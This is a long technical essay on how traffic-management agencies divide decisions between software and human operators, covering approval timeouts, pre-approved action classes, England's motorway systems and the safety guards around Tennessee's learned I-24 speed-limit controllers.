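It is also doubtful how far deny on timeout could have achieved its purpose, because it makes a plan depend on review without making anyone carry out the review. An operator can block a plan by ignoring the request and never has to give a reason, which is convenient for a city that would rather not take motorway traffic. The switch moved the burden of acting from the agencies that wanted a plan to those that opposed it, so such a city then had to object before the time ran out.

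### What a recorded approval means

If the system denies requests that time out, an approval in the log means that somebody accepted the request, however quickly. If it approves them, the operator may have checked the plan and agreed, read it and let the timer run out, or never seen it. In the example with five independent agencies, 41% of the good plans that went ahead would then include at least one approval that came from a timeout.

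Counting a timeout as approval makes it hard to judge the recommendations from the log. The Federal Highway Administration reports that operators seldom declined a plan, but San Diego's system used approve on timeout for nearly all of its official operation, so the low number of refusals could reflect inattention rather than good recommendations. Suppose operators answer only 10 of 100 requests and refuse 2 of those. A log that counts expired timers as approvals will show a refusal rate of 2%, although operators refused 20% of the requests they answered.

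On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the switch moved the system from management by consent to management by exception. Some human agreement remained, but it came earlier and from different people. According to the Federal Highway Administration, the agencies had agreed on an operational framework, a document that set the conditions for using each agency's assets. An approval by timeout rests on that kind of agreement, so it shows only that managers accepted a type of action under certain conditions. Most people would read "approved" in a log to mean that someone thought the specific plan was right for that afternoon.

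The log should therefore use different entries for an operator's approval and an expired timer. Recording whether anyone opened the request would also help, because an operator who reads a plan and lets the timer run out has at least had a chance to notice the burst main.

### Asking someone else

Instead of relying on a default, the system can escalate an unanswered request to a second person. The Federal Highway Administration similarly recommends checking whether staff at other control rooms are available and, if not, whether another representative or agency can step in.

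Escalating missed requests to a backup can help a lot. If the backup answers 80% of the requests that the first operator misses, an agency's response rate rises from 90% to 98%. Under deny on timeout, a good plan that needs approval from five agencies then proceeds 90% of the time, up from 59%. Under approve on timeout, the chance that a bad plan gets past the one agency with a reason to refuse falls from 10% to 2%.

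These figures again assume that the two people miss requests independently, but a supervisor in the same room will probably be busy with the same emergency. A colleague at another agency is more likely to be free but may not know about the burst main, and so may answer promptly without being any better informed than the software. Waiting for a second person also takes time, so escalation suits a three-hour lane closure better than a queue that may clear in 20 minutes.

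Agencies can also share a control room. The Federal Highway Administration points out that operators who already work in the same place can coordinate quickly. An operator can see that a colleague is on the phone and ask about the plan after the call. However, a single large incident could occupy everyone in the room.

### Defaults for each type of action, and partial approval

San Diego's settings let the agencies treat an unanswered request differently for different devices. Dion and Skabardonis conclude that signal timing and ramp metering plans should ideally take effect automatically, while sign messages generally require an operator's approval. That would reduce the number of requests, but a plan that needs all its parts would still have to wait for an operator to approve the sign message.

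Different defaults are therefore most useful when part of a plan can go ahead without the rest. The San Diego design would have suited this, because each plan consisted of separate commands, each to a particular system in a particular jurisdiction. The Federal Highway Administration describes an operator declining "his agency's part of the plan", but that phrase does not establish that the other parts would go ahead.

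The remaining parts of a plan may do harm without the missing one. If Caltrans approves a sign that sends drivers to a city street and the city does not answer, the diverted traffic will meet signals with their ordinary timings. The plan's score also no longer applies, because the system simulated the complete plan. A sensible rule would require the sign and the signals on its detour to change together or not at all, but let an unrelated ramp meter change separately. The system could also simulate the reduced plan before using it, though this would add a further wait.

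*High-Level Requirements for the US-75 Integrated Corridor in Dallas, Texas* (2008) specifies that operators must be able to accept, reject or modify a request, cancel a plan, or ask for an alternative. A city could, for example, modify a plan to accept a diversion but keep one junction out of it. The system had to send its requests within two minutes of selecting a plan, but the list of operator controls does not cover a request that nobody answers.

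USDOT reports that the Dallas team later removed the step in which a coordinator approved each plan, and the system sent plans directly to the agencies. One person's absence could no longer hold up the whole response. Each city activated its own part, so if one did not answer, its signals probably stayed unchanged while the others went ahead. That would combine deny on timeout with partial approval. Engineers had agreed on each plan's content beforehand, but this offers only limited reassurance if the plan then runs without one city's part.

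### Telling the system that nobody is there

Many failures to answer are predictable. A city whose control room closes at 7 p.m. will not answer a request at 2 a.m., even with a longer timer or a second message to the same room. An explicit off-duty status lets the agency decide in advance how to handle requests during those hours. It might make its signals unavailable overnight or put a few of them on auto approve.

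If two of the five agencies in the example are off duty and the system plans around their devices, a plan needs only three answers and proceeds 73% of the time under deny on timeout. The system also avoids recording an approval that nobody could have given. San Diego had the "unavailable" setting, and local operators could withdraw their signals, which is most of what this approach requires.

This works only if someone keeps the agency's status up to date. If an operator goes home without changing it, the system waits for an answer that will not come. The software could instead treat an agency as off duty whenever nobody is logged in, but it would still be wrong when an operator leaves the screen unattended without logging out.

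Off-duty status is best for predictable absences and escalation for unexpected ones. If an agency uses both, its timeout default will matter much less often, mainly when an operator is present but too busy to answer. That is also when the operator is most likely to know a reason to refuse, so denying on timeout is the safer default for any action that could do serious harm.

Agencies should settle these rules before they buy the software. Caltrans' *System Engineering Documents*, its guidance for corridor projects, advises teams to write requirements for people and organisations as well as for software, and to discuss in depth who or what will perform each function. A timeout default determines who or what controls a city's signals when the control room is empty, but it is easy to overlook because it looks like a technical setting.

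## Which actions can be approved in advance

A timeout setting matters only after the software has sent someone an approval request. An authority may do better to approve some actions in advance, so that the software can take them without sending a request.

### Agreeing on a plan and waiving approval of its use

"Approved in advance" can mean two things. An authority may have agreed on what a plan contains, such as the signal timings for a diversion, but still want someone to decide each time whether to use it. Or it may have agreed that the software can act without further approval. Dallas began with the first arrangement, with a coordinator approving each use. The Federal Highway Administration also describes a decision support system that assembles a plan from agreed signal timings and sign messages, then sends it to operators to approve or decline.

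An authority can also waive approval without having agreed on the plan. San Diego's agencies did this with their "auto approve" setting, which covered each device individually but not the combinations in which the software used them. For an auto-approval class, people need to decide exactly what the software may do and then agree that it may do so without approval each time.

ITIL, a widely used framework for managing IT services, uses the term "standard change" for a change that is low-risk, well understood and fully documented. Staff assess the risk and authorise the procedure once, then repeat it without further authorisation until the procedure changes. Replacing a failed disk with an identical one is a typical example.

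The idea applies only partly to traffic control. Replacing a disk has much the same result on any day, but eight more seconds of green light can clear a queue at 11 a.m. and block the next junction at 8 a.m. A traffic authority therefore has to specify the road conditions under which an action is approved as carefully as the action itself.

### Tests for an auto-approval class

An action approved in advance should have a small effect on traffic that is easy to undo. The effect can last long after the command is reversed. An operator can restore a signal's old timings within a cycle or two, but when a sign has sent drivers off the motorway, switching it off does not return them to their original route or immediately clear the queue on the detour.

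The software also needs reliable inputs. *Automatic Incident Detection (AID)*, guidance from the World Road Association (PIARC), notes that detection software needs a low error rate if people are to trust it. For automatic action, false alarms usually matter more than misses. If a sensor misses a patch of ice, drivers are no worse off than they would be without the sensor, but if it reports ice on a dry road, the software acts when it should not. An authority should measure the two rates separately at each site, because a detector can be unreliable even when the national average is good.

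An action should be approved in advance only if waiting for a person to review it each time would do substantial harm. That harm depends partly on when the software requests approval. Rush hour comes at about the same time each weekday, so the software can request approval for a rush-hour measure 15 minutes before anyone needs it, but it can't do this for a crash. If an authority can cut the delay by having requests sent earlier, it should try that before giving up the review.

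An action approved in advance should affect only the authority's own roads, or roads whose owners have agreed to that class of action. A sign on one authority's motorway can fill another authority's street with traffic and conflict with the rules there. The Federal Highway Administration notes that many jurisdictions restrict lorries on certain roads, and that some do not allow signs to tell drivers directly to divert. A message telling all traffic to leave the motorway may therefore be acceptable at one exit but not at the next.

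A system separate from the recommending software should enforce the limits on pre-approved actions. Otherwise, a single fault could produce both a bad recommendation and the permission to carry it out.

Unreliable inputs or missing limits should rule out a class of actions, because nobody can then predict what the software will do. Actions that affect a neighbour's roads need the neighbour's consent. The size of the effect has to be weighed against the harm from waiting, so a fairly large effect may be acceptable if the delay would be worse.

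### One complete class definition

"Minor signal adjustments in response to congestion" would be useless as a class, because an engineer and a software supplier could read it in completely different ways. The invented example below is specific enough for someone to check whether an action belongs to it:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Move green time from the side streets to eastbound traffic on Mill Road, keeping the cycle length at 120 seconds |
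| Permitted range | 2 to 8 seconds per cycle, with no reduction in pedestrian crossing times |
| Places | The junctions with Park Street, Union Street and Station Road, all run by the city |
| Hours | Weekdays from 6.30 a.m. to 8 p.m., but not at Park Street from 8 to 9 a.m. or 3 to 4 p.m. on school days |
| Preconditions | Eastbound queue over 120 metres for three cycles; side-street queues under 60 metres; all detectors working, with readings less than 2 minutes old; no incident, roadworks or other response plan nearby |
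| Duration | 15 minutes, after which the signal returns to its stored plan; an operator can end it sooner |
| Cap on repeated use | Three times a day at each junction, at least 30 minutes apart; any further request goes to an operator |
| Owner | The city's signal operations manager |
| Expiry date | 31 December 2027, or earlier if the software, detectors or junction layout change |

Suppose that at 5.10 p.m. the eastbound queue at Union Street has been longer than 120 metres for three cycles. The software adds 6 seconds of green, and at 5.25 the signal returns to its stored plan. If the side-street queue has already reached 70 metres, the software must instead leave the signal unchanged or refer the decision to an operator.

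The range for pedestrians should have its own entry because people often cross a main road while the side street has green. Taking 8 seconds from the side street could otherwise cut the time they have to cross.

A definition of this kind lets the people who approve it calculate the worst case. Three uses of 15 minutes cover about 22 cycles, so the software can take at most 3 minutes of green a day from a side street. Without the cap, the same action could take 8 seconds in every cycle for thirteen and a half hours, a total of 54 minutes, and few councillors would regard that as the same policy.

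Preconditions can also limit a device to situations where it is safe to use. Dion and Skabardonis report that in San Diego, Caltrans allowed sign messages that alternate between two screens only for incidents blocking two or more lanes, and only where approaching traffic was already moving at less than 35 mph. Drivers might slow down to read both screens, which would be a hazard at 65 mph.

Each class of actions approved in advance needs an owner, so that a side-street resident with a complaint can reach someone who can change the class. It also needs an expiry date, so that the owner reviews it even if nobody complains, for example after a new school has opened on Union Street. Both are easy to leave out because the software runs without them.

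### When a review is worth its cost

A review prevents some harm, but it also takes up an operator's time, delays good actions and occasionally blocks one. It pays when:

$$q\,r\,H > c + (1-q)(D + fB)$$

Here $q$ is the chance that a recommendation is harmful, $r$ is the share of harmful recommendations that the operator catches, and $H$ is the harm that a harmful recommendation does. The left side is the average harm that reviewing a recommendation prevents. On the right, $c$ is the cost of the review, $D$ is the average loss from delaying a good recommendation, $f$ is the share of good recommendations that the operator wrongly refuses, and $B$ is the benefit lost with each of those refusals.

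The figures below are illustrative. They compare an ice warning on a motorway sign with opening a closed lane to traffic.

| | Ice warning | Opening a closed lane |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the recommendation is harmful, $q$ | 5% | 2% |
| Share of harmful ones caught, $r$ | 50% | 95% |
| Harm, $H$ | £20 | £200,000 |
| Cost of review, $c$ | £2 | £10 |
| Cost of delay, $D$ | £50 | £500 |
| Share of good ones refused, $f$ | 2% | 1% |
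| Benefit, $B$ | £500 | £5,000 |
| **Harm prevented per review** | **£0.50** | **£3,800** |
| **Cost per review** | **£59** | **£549** |

A false ice warning slows some drivers for no reason, and the operator would catch only half of these false alarms because ice is hard to see on camera. Reviewing the warning costs more than a hundred times what it saves. The costs of delay and refusals are guesses, but even if both were zero, the £2 of operator time would exceed the 50p of harm prevented.

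If traffic has a one-in-ten chance of hitting the obstruction when a blocked lane is opened, and the crash costs £2 million, the operator's review saves about seven times what it costs. The review would still cover its cost if the operator caught only one blocked lane in seven.

Better detection could make the review no longer worthwhile. With the other figures unchanged, this would happen once fewer than about 1 in 340 recommended openings would be harmful. An authority would need roughly 1,000 recommendations in a row without a harmful one to be reasonably confident that the rate was that low, and it would have to restart the count if the software changed.

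The rule is most useful for identifying which numbers matter. For the ice warning, no plausible value of $r$ makes the review worthwhile, so there is little point in training operators to spot ice on camera. For the lane, whether review is worthwhile depends mainly on $q$ and $H$, which are the hardest figures to estimate because harmful openings are rare. An authority that cannot estimate them to within a factor of ten should keep the review.

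### Weather signs, buses, fire engines and schools

The Federal Highway Administration gives "Watch for Ice on the Road", triggered by weather sensors, as an example of a simple automated strategy. The message is fixed, it does not reroute traffic, and a false warning delays drivers by only a few seconds. It is therefore well suited to automatic approval, as long as the sensors are accurate. San Diego's defaults for whole types of asset were too coarse, because the same sign can show an ice warning or an instruction to leave the motorway, and the two need different treatment.

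Bus priority at signals also suits advance approval. A bus approaching a junction sends a request, and the controller holds the green for a few more seconds or brings the next green forward. Many systems grant priority only to buses that are running late. The bus would reach the stop line before an operator could review the request. Each request has a small effect that ends within a cycle or two. On a road with a bus every two minutes in each direction, though, the requests would almost never stop, so the approval needs to include a minimum interval between granted requests or a limit on how much green the side street can lose.

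A dispatcher should approve each bus diversion when it is recommended, not in advance. San Diego's software could recommend a diversion when the predicted travel time on the normal route was well above average. The recommendation also depended on ridership and whether the alternative route was open. If the forecast is wrong, passengers waiting at the stops the bus misses may lose time for no reason. A dispatcher has time to check, since a diversion worth making will usually still be worth making two minutes later.

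Emergency-vehicle priority is the most disruptive of these signal changes. It interrupts the normal sequence to give a fire engine a green light, and the surrounding signals may need several cycles to get back into coordination, so it does badly on the test of small effects. But the fire engine may be only seconds from the junction, and a delay could be fatal. A person has also already made the important decision by sending the fire engine. A traffic operator reviewing the request would have no reason to question that decision and would only check that the request was genuine, which the equipment can do faster. Advance approval mainly requires secure identification of the vehicle, a rule for when two emergency vehicles arrive on crossing roads, and protection for pedestrians who are already crossing.

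Detours past schools are much less suitable for advance approval. San Diego's agencies had kept routes near schools out of their response plans, but in July 2014 they allowed the software to use them as detours during the summer holidays. This precondition is sensible because software can check a date reliably but would have difficulty detecting whether children are walking home. It was stricter than necessary, since the safety concern was about the start and end of the school day, and a rule based on hours could have left the routes available at 9 p.m. in term time. But the holiday rule is simpler, and it also protects children who stay late for a concert or a football match.

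Meeting the date condition made a route eligible for a plan, but did not make its detour a good candidate for automatic use, because the detour sent motorway traffic onto city streets and drivers could not be called back. Since March, the agencies had been using approve on timeout, which approves a request if nobody responds in time. A detour past a school could therefore have gone ahead that summer without anyone reading the request.

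### England's motorways

National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and major A-roads, lets software make some decisions and operators make others on the same stretch of road.

Queue warnings are automatic. MIDAS (Motorway Incident Detection and Automatic Signalling) detects slow or stationary traffic and sets signals upstream to warn approaching drivers. The Design Manual for Roads and Bridges' *TD 45/94* (1994) described this arrangement. A later edition, *Detection on the Motorway and Trunk Road Network* (2018), says the signals are automatic because manual control cannot match their speed and accuracy in protecting a queue.

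*Managed Motorways* (2012), published by the Highways Agency, a predecessor of National Highways, set out the rules for motorways where the hard shoulder was a part-time lane. The MIDAS software could set signs and signals on up to five gantries on the approach to an incident, and the speed limit could fall by no more than 20 mph from one gantry to the next. The speed limits were mandatory, so police could enforce limits set by software without anyone approving each one. An action with legal force can evidently still be suitable for advance approval if the range of permitted settings is narrow and waiting for approval would be dangerous.

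Opening the hard shoulder to traffic requires an operator. According to National Highways' *Dynamic hard shoulder enhancements*, England has seven sections of motorway where this happens, with a total length of 63 miles. *Managed Motorways* describes the procedure:

1. The software alerts the operator when traffic reaches a set threshold.
2. The operator checks the hard shoulder and the emergency areas beside it on camera. Patrols may have to move vehicles, and the operator contacts drivers in the emergency areas so that none of them pulls out as the lane opens.
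3. The speed limit in the other lanes falls, typically to 60 mph.
4. The operator checks the hard shoulder again, one section at a time, starting at the far end and working back towards the oncoming traffic. As soon as the operator confirms that a section is clear, the software opens it by showing a speed limit above it.
5. If a vehicle or other obstruction appears, the opening stops until someone has cleared it.

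A Department for Transport answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Transport* gives the same sequence, in which traffic reaches a threshold, the section is checked by camera, and the operator opens it. The software lets the operator open the sections only in the right order, and it opens each one immediately after the check, before another vehicle has time to stop there.

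Waiting causes problems here too. *Managed Motorways* warns that opening too late can cause traffic to break down and increase the risk of rear-end crashes, while opening too early mainly causes minor delays from the lower speed limit. The agency therefore alerted operators early. Each motorway's threshold had to allow for how long the checks take and how quickly traffic builds up before the peak. This let the operator spend several minutes on a check that protects against a very serious mistake, with little effect on traffic.

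However, the check covers only the moment the hard shoulder opens. Traffic has used the hard shoulder of the M6 on the Bromford Viaduct in Birmingham since April 2014, and Highways Magazine reports three fatal collisions there, two of which involved vehicles that had stopped in the hard shoulder while it was open. National Highways decided to have a dedicated team monitor the stretch. A lane can become dangerous by 7.50 even if the approval to open it at 7.30 was correct, so an action that lasts for hours needs monitoring throughout.

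### Stopped vehicles: an automatic sign and a human closure

On England's "all lane running" motorways, the hard shoulder is a permanent traffic lane, so a car that breaks down between emergency areas may have to stop in moving traffic. National Highways has installed radar there to detect stopped vehicles. A spokesperson quoted by Highways Magazine said the system automatically shows drivers a "report of obstruction" sign and alerts the control room, where operators investigate. According to National Highways' *Stopped vehicle detection upgrades*, an operator can then look at the incident on camera, close lanes with a red X, adjust the speed limits and send a traffic officer.

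The Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026) gives the latest test results. The testers watched 24 hours of camera footage from each motorway scheme, noted every vehicle that stopped, and compared these stops with the radar's alerts.

| | Target | 2024 (12 schemes) | 2025 (25 schemes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicles detected | At least 80% | 86% | 85% |
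| Alerts that were false | Below 15% | 6% | 5% |
| Average time to an alert | At most 20 seconds | 12.9 seconds | 16.2 seconds |

Highways Magazine's *Smart motorway failings 'simply unacceptable'* (2022) reported that the system detected only 67.5% of stopped vehicles in the regulator's first assessment. In 2025, the radar detected 786 of 926, or about 85%. If each detected vehicle produced one alert, the radar gave about 41 false alerts in a day across all 25 schemes, or fewer than two per scheme. This low rate supports setting the sign automatically.

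The radar missed 140 vehicles and took longer than 20 seconds to detect 12% of the others. Only about three-quarters of all stopped vehicles therefore led to an alert within 20 seconds. This is a reason to keep other ways of finding stopped vehicles, such as cameras, patrols and phone calls. It does not justify requiring an operator to approve the sign's warnings, because an operator cannot approve a warning about a car that the radar has missed.

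Performance also varied between places. Of the 75 scores for individual schemes, 13 missed their target. On the M1 between junctions 13 and 16, the detection rate was below 80% for the third year in a row. The 2025 score of 76% came from only 29 stopped vehicles, and two more detections would have met the target, so that result means little by itself. Three consecutive misses are harder to attribute to chance, although National Highways said different equipment faults caused those in 2023 and 2024.

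A stopped car is just as urgent a reason to close a lane as to show a warning, but the closure waits for an operator, probably in part because it needs more information. The design manual requires an alert to identify the correct carriageway and to be accurate to within 25 metres along the road, but not to identify the lane. A red X over the wrong lane would move traffic into the one with the stopped car.

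The automatic sign also makes waiting for the operator's review less dangerous. At 1,000 vehicles an hour in each lane, the highest flow at which the manual's detection standard applies, about 17 vehicles a minute approach the stopped car in its own lane. If the sign had to wait for approval too, a one-minute review would leave those 17 drivers without a warning. With the sign already on, they at least know to watch for a hazard while the operator finds the camera. Other authorities could copy this by letting software take the small, reversible step at once and asking a person to approve the larger one.

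### Repeated use and unfair results

A class of actions can pass every test and still do harm if the software uses it often enough. Drivers who keep seeing false warnings may stop slowing down for them. *Managed Motorways* warned that drivers may also lose respect for the lower speed limit if operators open the hard shoulder when traffic does not justify it. It also advised operators not to close the shoulder if they expected to reopen it soon, since each change makes drivers switch lanes and adds risk. In San Diego, some members of the project team resisted a lower threshold for response plans because they feared that frequent plans would disrupt the corridor.

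Repeating an action can also be unfair. Suppose a signal change saves 1,000 people on a main road 3 seconds each and delays 100 people on a side street by 20 seconds each. It saves 3,000 person-seconds and adds 2,000, so a system that minimises total delay will choose it every time. After 200 uses, each person on the main road has saved 10 minutes and each person on the side street has lost more than an hour. If the side street leads to a hospital or a poor neighbourhood with few other ways out, the total time saved does little to justify the change.

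This is a serious objection to approving actions on their individual merits, but it is not a reason to go back to having an operator approve each one. An operator who sees one request at a time is no better placed than the software to judge the total, and would probably approve all 200. The remedy has to address the total, by capping the delay this class of actions can impose on each street and regularly counting which streets have borne it.

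Consent from the neighbouring authority helps only partly. In one of the Federal Highway Administration's examples, the local agency provides the information that the software uses to rank roads for a diversion, so it can put a street with a playground at the bottom of the list. But if the software always starts at the top, the same residents will get the diverted traffic after nearly every crash. The agency could set a yearly limit on diversions for each road. Once a road reached its limit, the software would use the next one on the list, or an operator would have to decide whether to use the first one again.

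## Limits that hold whether or not a person approves

A cap on how much green time a side street can lose protects people only if something enforces it. A safety guard is a fixed rule, in software or hardware, that blocks or replaces an unsafe command, no matter who approved it. Guards matter most for auto-approval classes, where nobody checks the individual actions, but they also help when an operator approves a bad command by mistake.

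### Timing limits at a junction

The controller at a junction is a computer in a roadside cabinet that switches the lights. Engineers store timing limits in it, and it applies them to every change, whether an operator, an adaptive system or a machine-learning model requested it. The examples below are for a 50 km/h road and use values common in American practice.

| Limit | What it prevents | Example |
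|---|---|---|
| Minimum green | A green that ends before waiting drivers have got moving | 7 seconds |
| Yellow | A red that catches drivers who are too close to stop | 1 second to react and 2.3 seconds to cover the braking distance: 3.3 seconds |
| All-red, when every approach has a red light | A crash between the last car through and the first from the side | 26 metres (a 20-metre junction and a 6-metre car) at 13.9 m/s: 1.9 seconds |
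| Pedestrian clearance | Traffic starting while someone is still crossing | 14 metres at 1.07 m/s: 13.1 seconds |

These limits depend on assumptions about the people using the junction. Someone who steps off the kerb as the clearance time begins and walks at 0.8 m/s will still be 3.5 metres from the far side when it ends.

The controller can fail, so the cabinet also contains a conflict monitor, a separate device that measures the voltage reaching the lamps. Engineers give it a list of movements that must never have green together. If two conflicting movements both have green for about half a second, the monitor overrides the controller and switches the signals to flashing mode, typically flashing red in every direction, until a technician resets it. It can detect a faulty switch or a crossed wire as well as bad software. The drawback of flashing mode is that the junction works like a four-way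 stop and pedestrians lose their signal.

None of this equipment checks whether a timing suits the traffic. Suppose software gives the approach from a hospital its minimum green of 7 seconds in every 120-second cycle. About three cars get through each cycle, or 90 an hour. If 150 arrive each hour, the queue grows by 60 cars an hour, delaying patients and staff. The green meets the minimum, the yellow is correct and no two greens conflict, so neither the controller nor the monitor intervenes.

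Software can also apply limits before it makes a choice, through action masking, which removes forbidden options from the list. *Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (2026) proposes masking every option except keeping the current green until it has lasted the minimum time. If the software later chooses a different phase, a yellow comes first automatically. The controller's own limits are still necessary because a software fault could also disable the mask.

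### How Tennessee trained its speed-limit controllers

The I-24 motorway near Nashville has the best-documented safeguards around a learned controller. Gantries about half a mile apart show variable speed limits along 17 miles of road. Learned controllers took over setting the limits on 8 March 2024, after tests on live data that did not affect the signs (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Real-World Deployment and Assessment...*).

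The team used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which ones earn a high score. They trained the software in a traffic simulator, with eight controllers on a seven-mile stretch upstream of a busy entry ramp. Heavy traffic created a queue in the first simulated hour, and half as much traffic let it clear in the second. The score fell for high speed limits in congested traffic, and rose for gradual slowdowns before a queue and for high limits when traffic allowed them. The team assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs.

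Every controller uses the same learned policy, the rule that turns traffic readings into a speed limit. This let the team train the policy on eight controllers, then use it on 34 in a simulated test and 67 on the road. *MARVEL* (Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues, 2023) reports that the policy improved a safety measure by 63.4% in the simulated test, compared with no control. That result is weak evidence of how the policy affects crashes on the real road.

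A controller receives five numbers: the speed and density of traffic at its own detector, the same two readings for the next controller upstream, and the speed limit just chosen by the next controller downstream. It then selects a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The controllers choose in order, starting with the one farthest downstream.

### The mask and the other guards

The US manual on traffic signs allows limits to fall by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next in a slowdown. Training encouraged the policy to follow this rule but could not guarantee it, so a mask removes from its options any speed more than 10 mph above the next limit downstream. If the downstream limit is 30 mph, the controller can choose only 30 or 40. The next two gantries upstream can then show at most 50 and 60, so drivers start to see lower limits at least a mile and a half before the 30 mph sign.

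Further guards can change the limit after the policy has chosen it:

1. **Speed matching.** The control centre requires limits to stay close to actual speeds, so that staff can easily explain them to drivers. If the policy chooses 30 while traffic is moving at 52 mph, the guard rounds the traffic speed up to 60, but keeps the limit within 10 mph of the next one downstream. If that is 40, the sign shows 50. If the policy chooses 70 in dense traffic moving at 43 mph, the sign also shows 50. The guard does not change choices of 40, 50 or 60.
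2. **Maximum limit.** Six gantries in each direction have a maximum below 70 mph. The guard cuts any higher choice to that maximum.
3. **Bounce removal.** Limits of 30, 60 and 50 on successive gantries would encourage drivers to speed up and then brake. The guard replaces the middle limit with the higher of its neighbours, in this case 50.

The team's earlier paper, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), has a different rule for bounces. It uses the lower neighbour, which would make the middle sign 30. Either the team changed the rule or one of the equations contains an error. Both versions remove the bounce, but they give drivers limits 20 mph apart, so even a simple guard needs someone to check it. The team has published its code, so others can check the rule.

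The order of the guards matters too. Suppose the policy has chosen 70 mph for two neighbouring gantries, and operators have capped the downstream one at 50 mph for roadworks. The mask is applied before the cap, so it cannot prevent the resulting 20 mph drop between the gantries. In the published sequence, only the bounce check follows the cap. The control centre's own software checks the limits again before posting them and may catch the drop. Any authority that combines several guards should test the final command against all of them.

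### What operators can change

Operators on I-24 can set a custom maximum speed limit for a stretch of road, for example during roadworks, and the software can then post only that limit or a lower one. Operators do not approve each posted limit, but a single maximum restricts thousands of the limits the software later posts.

The same system posts speed limits but only recommends changes to signal timing, according to the *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (Castro and Barbour, 2025). Four cities manage the signals on the parallel road and its connecting routes, so the state would need their agreement before the system could change the timing directly. For lane closures, the system relies on information from control centre staff.

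Like adaptive signals, the system makes too many decisions for an operator to approve each one. Its 67 controllers each update every 30 seconds, which comes to 134 decisions a minute. Even if only one in ten changed a sign, an operator would get a request about every 4.5 seconds. The system made about 35 million decisions in its first six months and 70 million in its first year, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*.

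Operators would also often have had no information on which to base an approval. When traffic slowed unexpectedly, the policy responded in less than a minute on average, while a report took more than nine minutes to reach the control centre's database. Zhang and colleagues found that some staff had begun to treat an unusual drop in the speed limits as a sign of a crash and to check nearby cameras. As with England's stopped-vehicle signs, a person checks after the warning has gone up.

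### How often the guards stepped in

The learned policy was in control up to 98% of the time, meaning that no guard changed its choice. This figure leaves out the gantries with lower maximum limits and averages over the whole day:

| Share of decisions that no guard changed | Gantries with a 70 mph maximum | All gantries |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 98.4% | 81.3% |
| Westbound, peak hours | 93.0% | 78.4% |
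| Eastbound, all day | 97.6% | 87.4% |
| Eastbound, peak hours | 86.5% | 84.4% |

Leaving out the lower-limit gantries is reasonable. The policy does not account for their lower maximum, so it chooses 70 in light traffic and the guard routinely reduces it. The daily average is more misleading, because it includes many quiet hours when the right speed is the maximum. In the eastbound peak, guards changed about one decision in seven. The table also counts a masked choice as the policy's own, so it does not show how often the mask removed the speed the policy would otherwise have chosen.

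A posted speed limit can pass every guard and still be wrong. On a four-mile stretch covered by 276 cameras, the team checked whether drivers who were about to slow below 30 mph had just passed a 30 mph sign. Over 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, they had in 88.6% of cases. The older rule-based software, which ran in the background on the same data, would have warned them in 74.4%. Only 1.6% of the 30 mph warnings were false. But in about one slowdown in nine, drivers did not get the warning they needed, although the posted limits had been through all the guards.

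Much of the problem lay in the data. When the team gave the policy detailed camera data instead of radar averages, its success rate rose to 94.0%. When they judged the original system by the same radar data it used to make decisions, it appeared to succeed 98.0% of the time. A guard that relies on the controller's own sensors will miss much of what the controller misses, which is one reason to check the sensors before building the model, as the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams* (2026) advises.

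### Crashes before and after

Zhang and colleagues report that the speed-limit system reduced crashes by 26% and secondary crashes, which happen as a result of an earlier one, by 50%. They compared the year before the signs went live in June 2023 with the year after. The monthly averages were:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes where the limit was below the maximum | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
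| Crashes where the limit was at the maximum | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both together | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The 26% appears to be the 14% fall added to the 12% rise. That calculation assumes crashes would have risen by 12% everywhere without the system. If so, the correct figure is about 24%, since 18.4 would have grown to 20.7. But the assumption is doubtful, because crashes in free-flowing traffic have different causes from crashes at the back of a queue. The total number of crashes hardly changed, while traffic grew by 6.6%.

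There were no signs in the first year, so the team ran the algorithm on old radar data to estimate where it would have lowered the limit. If that data made congestion look more widespread than it was, some crashes would have been counted in the wrong row, and the table would show crashes falling in one row and rising in the other even if the system had no effect. The comparison is also weak evidence about machine learning, because the learned policy controlled the signs for less than four months of the second year, and the older software controlled them for most of the rest.

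Later evaluations found smaller effects. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) summarises the state's figures, which cover two and a half years before the signs began operating and a year and a half after. Primary crashes fell by 7%, from 1,811 to 1,679 a year, and rear-end crashes fell by 10%, while traffic grew by 8%. Fatal crashes fell by 11%, from nine a year to eight, which could easily be chance.

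Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, studied the speed limits and lane control signs together. Rear-end crashes fell by 14.0% and secondary crashes by 13.8%, much less than the earlier 50%. The 50% came from a fall of fewer than four crashes a month, and nobody has fully reconciled the differences between the state's crash databases. Gu and Han also found that the old radar data could not fully represent traffic before the change, which casts further doubt on the first comparison.

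They also found that peak congestion began 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer. The system's cautious settings were probably the cause, although traffic towards Nashville had also grown by 10%. Drivers in the fast lane were the least likely to obey the speed limits, and no guard on the software can change that.

A moderate reduction in crashes at the back of queues is plausible. Elsewhere, in Virginia, rear-end crash rates fell by 9% and fatal and injury crash rates by 22%, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026). But none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the learned policy. The evidence that the policy gives better warnings than the older software is stronger than the evidence that it prevents more crashes.

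### Filters for language models

A language model can read a crash report or an engineer's note, which conventional signal software cannot, but the model can also produce a command that no signal should carry out. Designs from 2025 and 2026 therefore put fixed rules or a conventional controller between the model and the signal.

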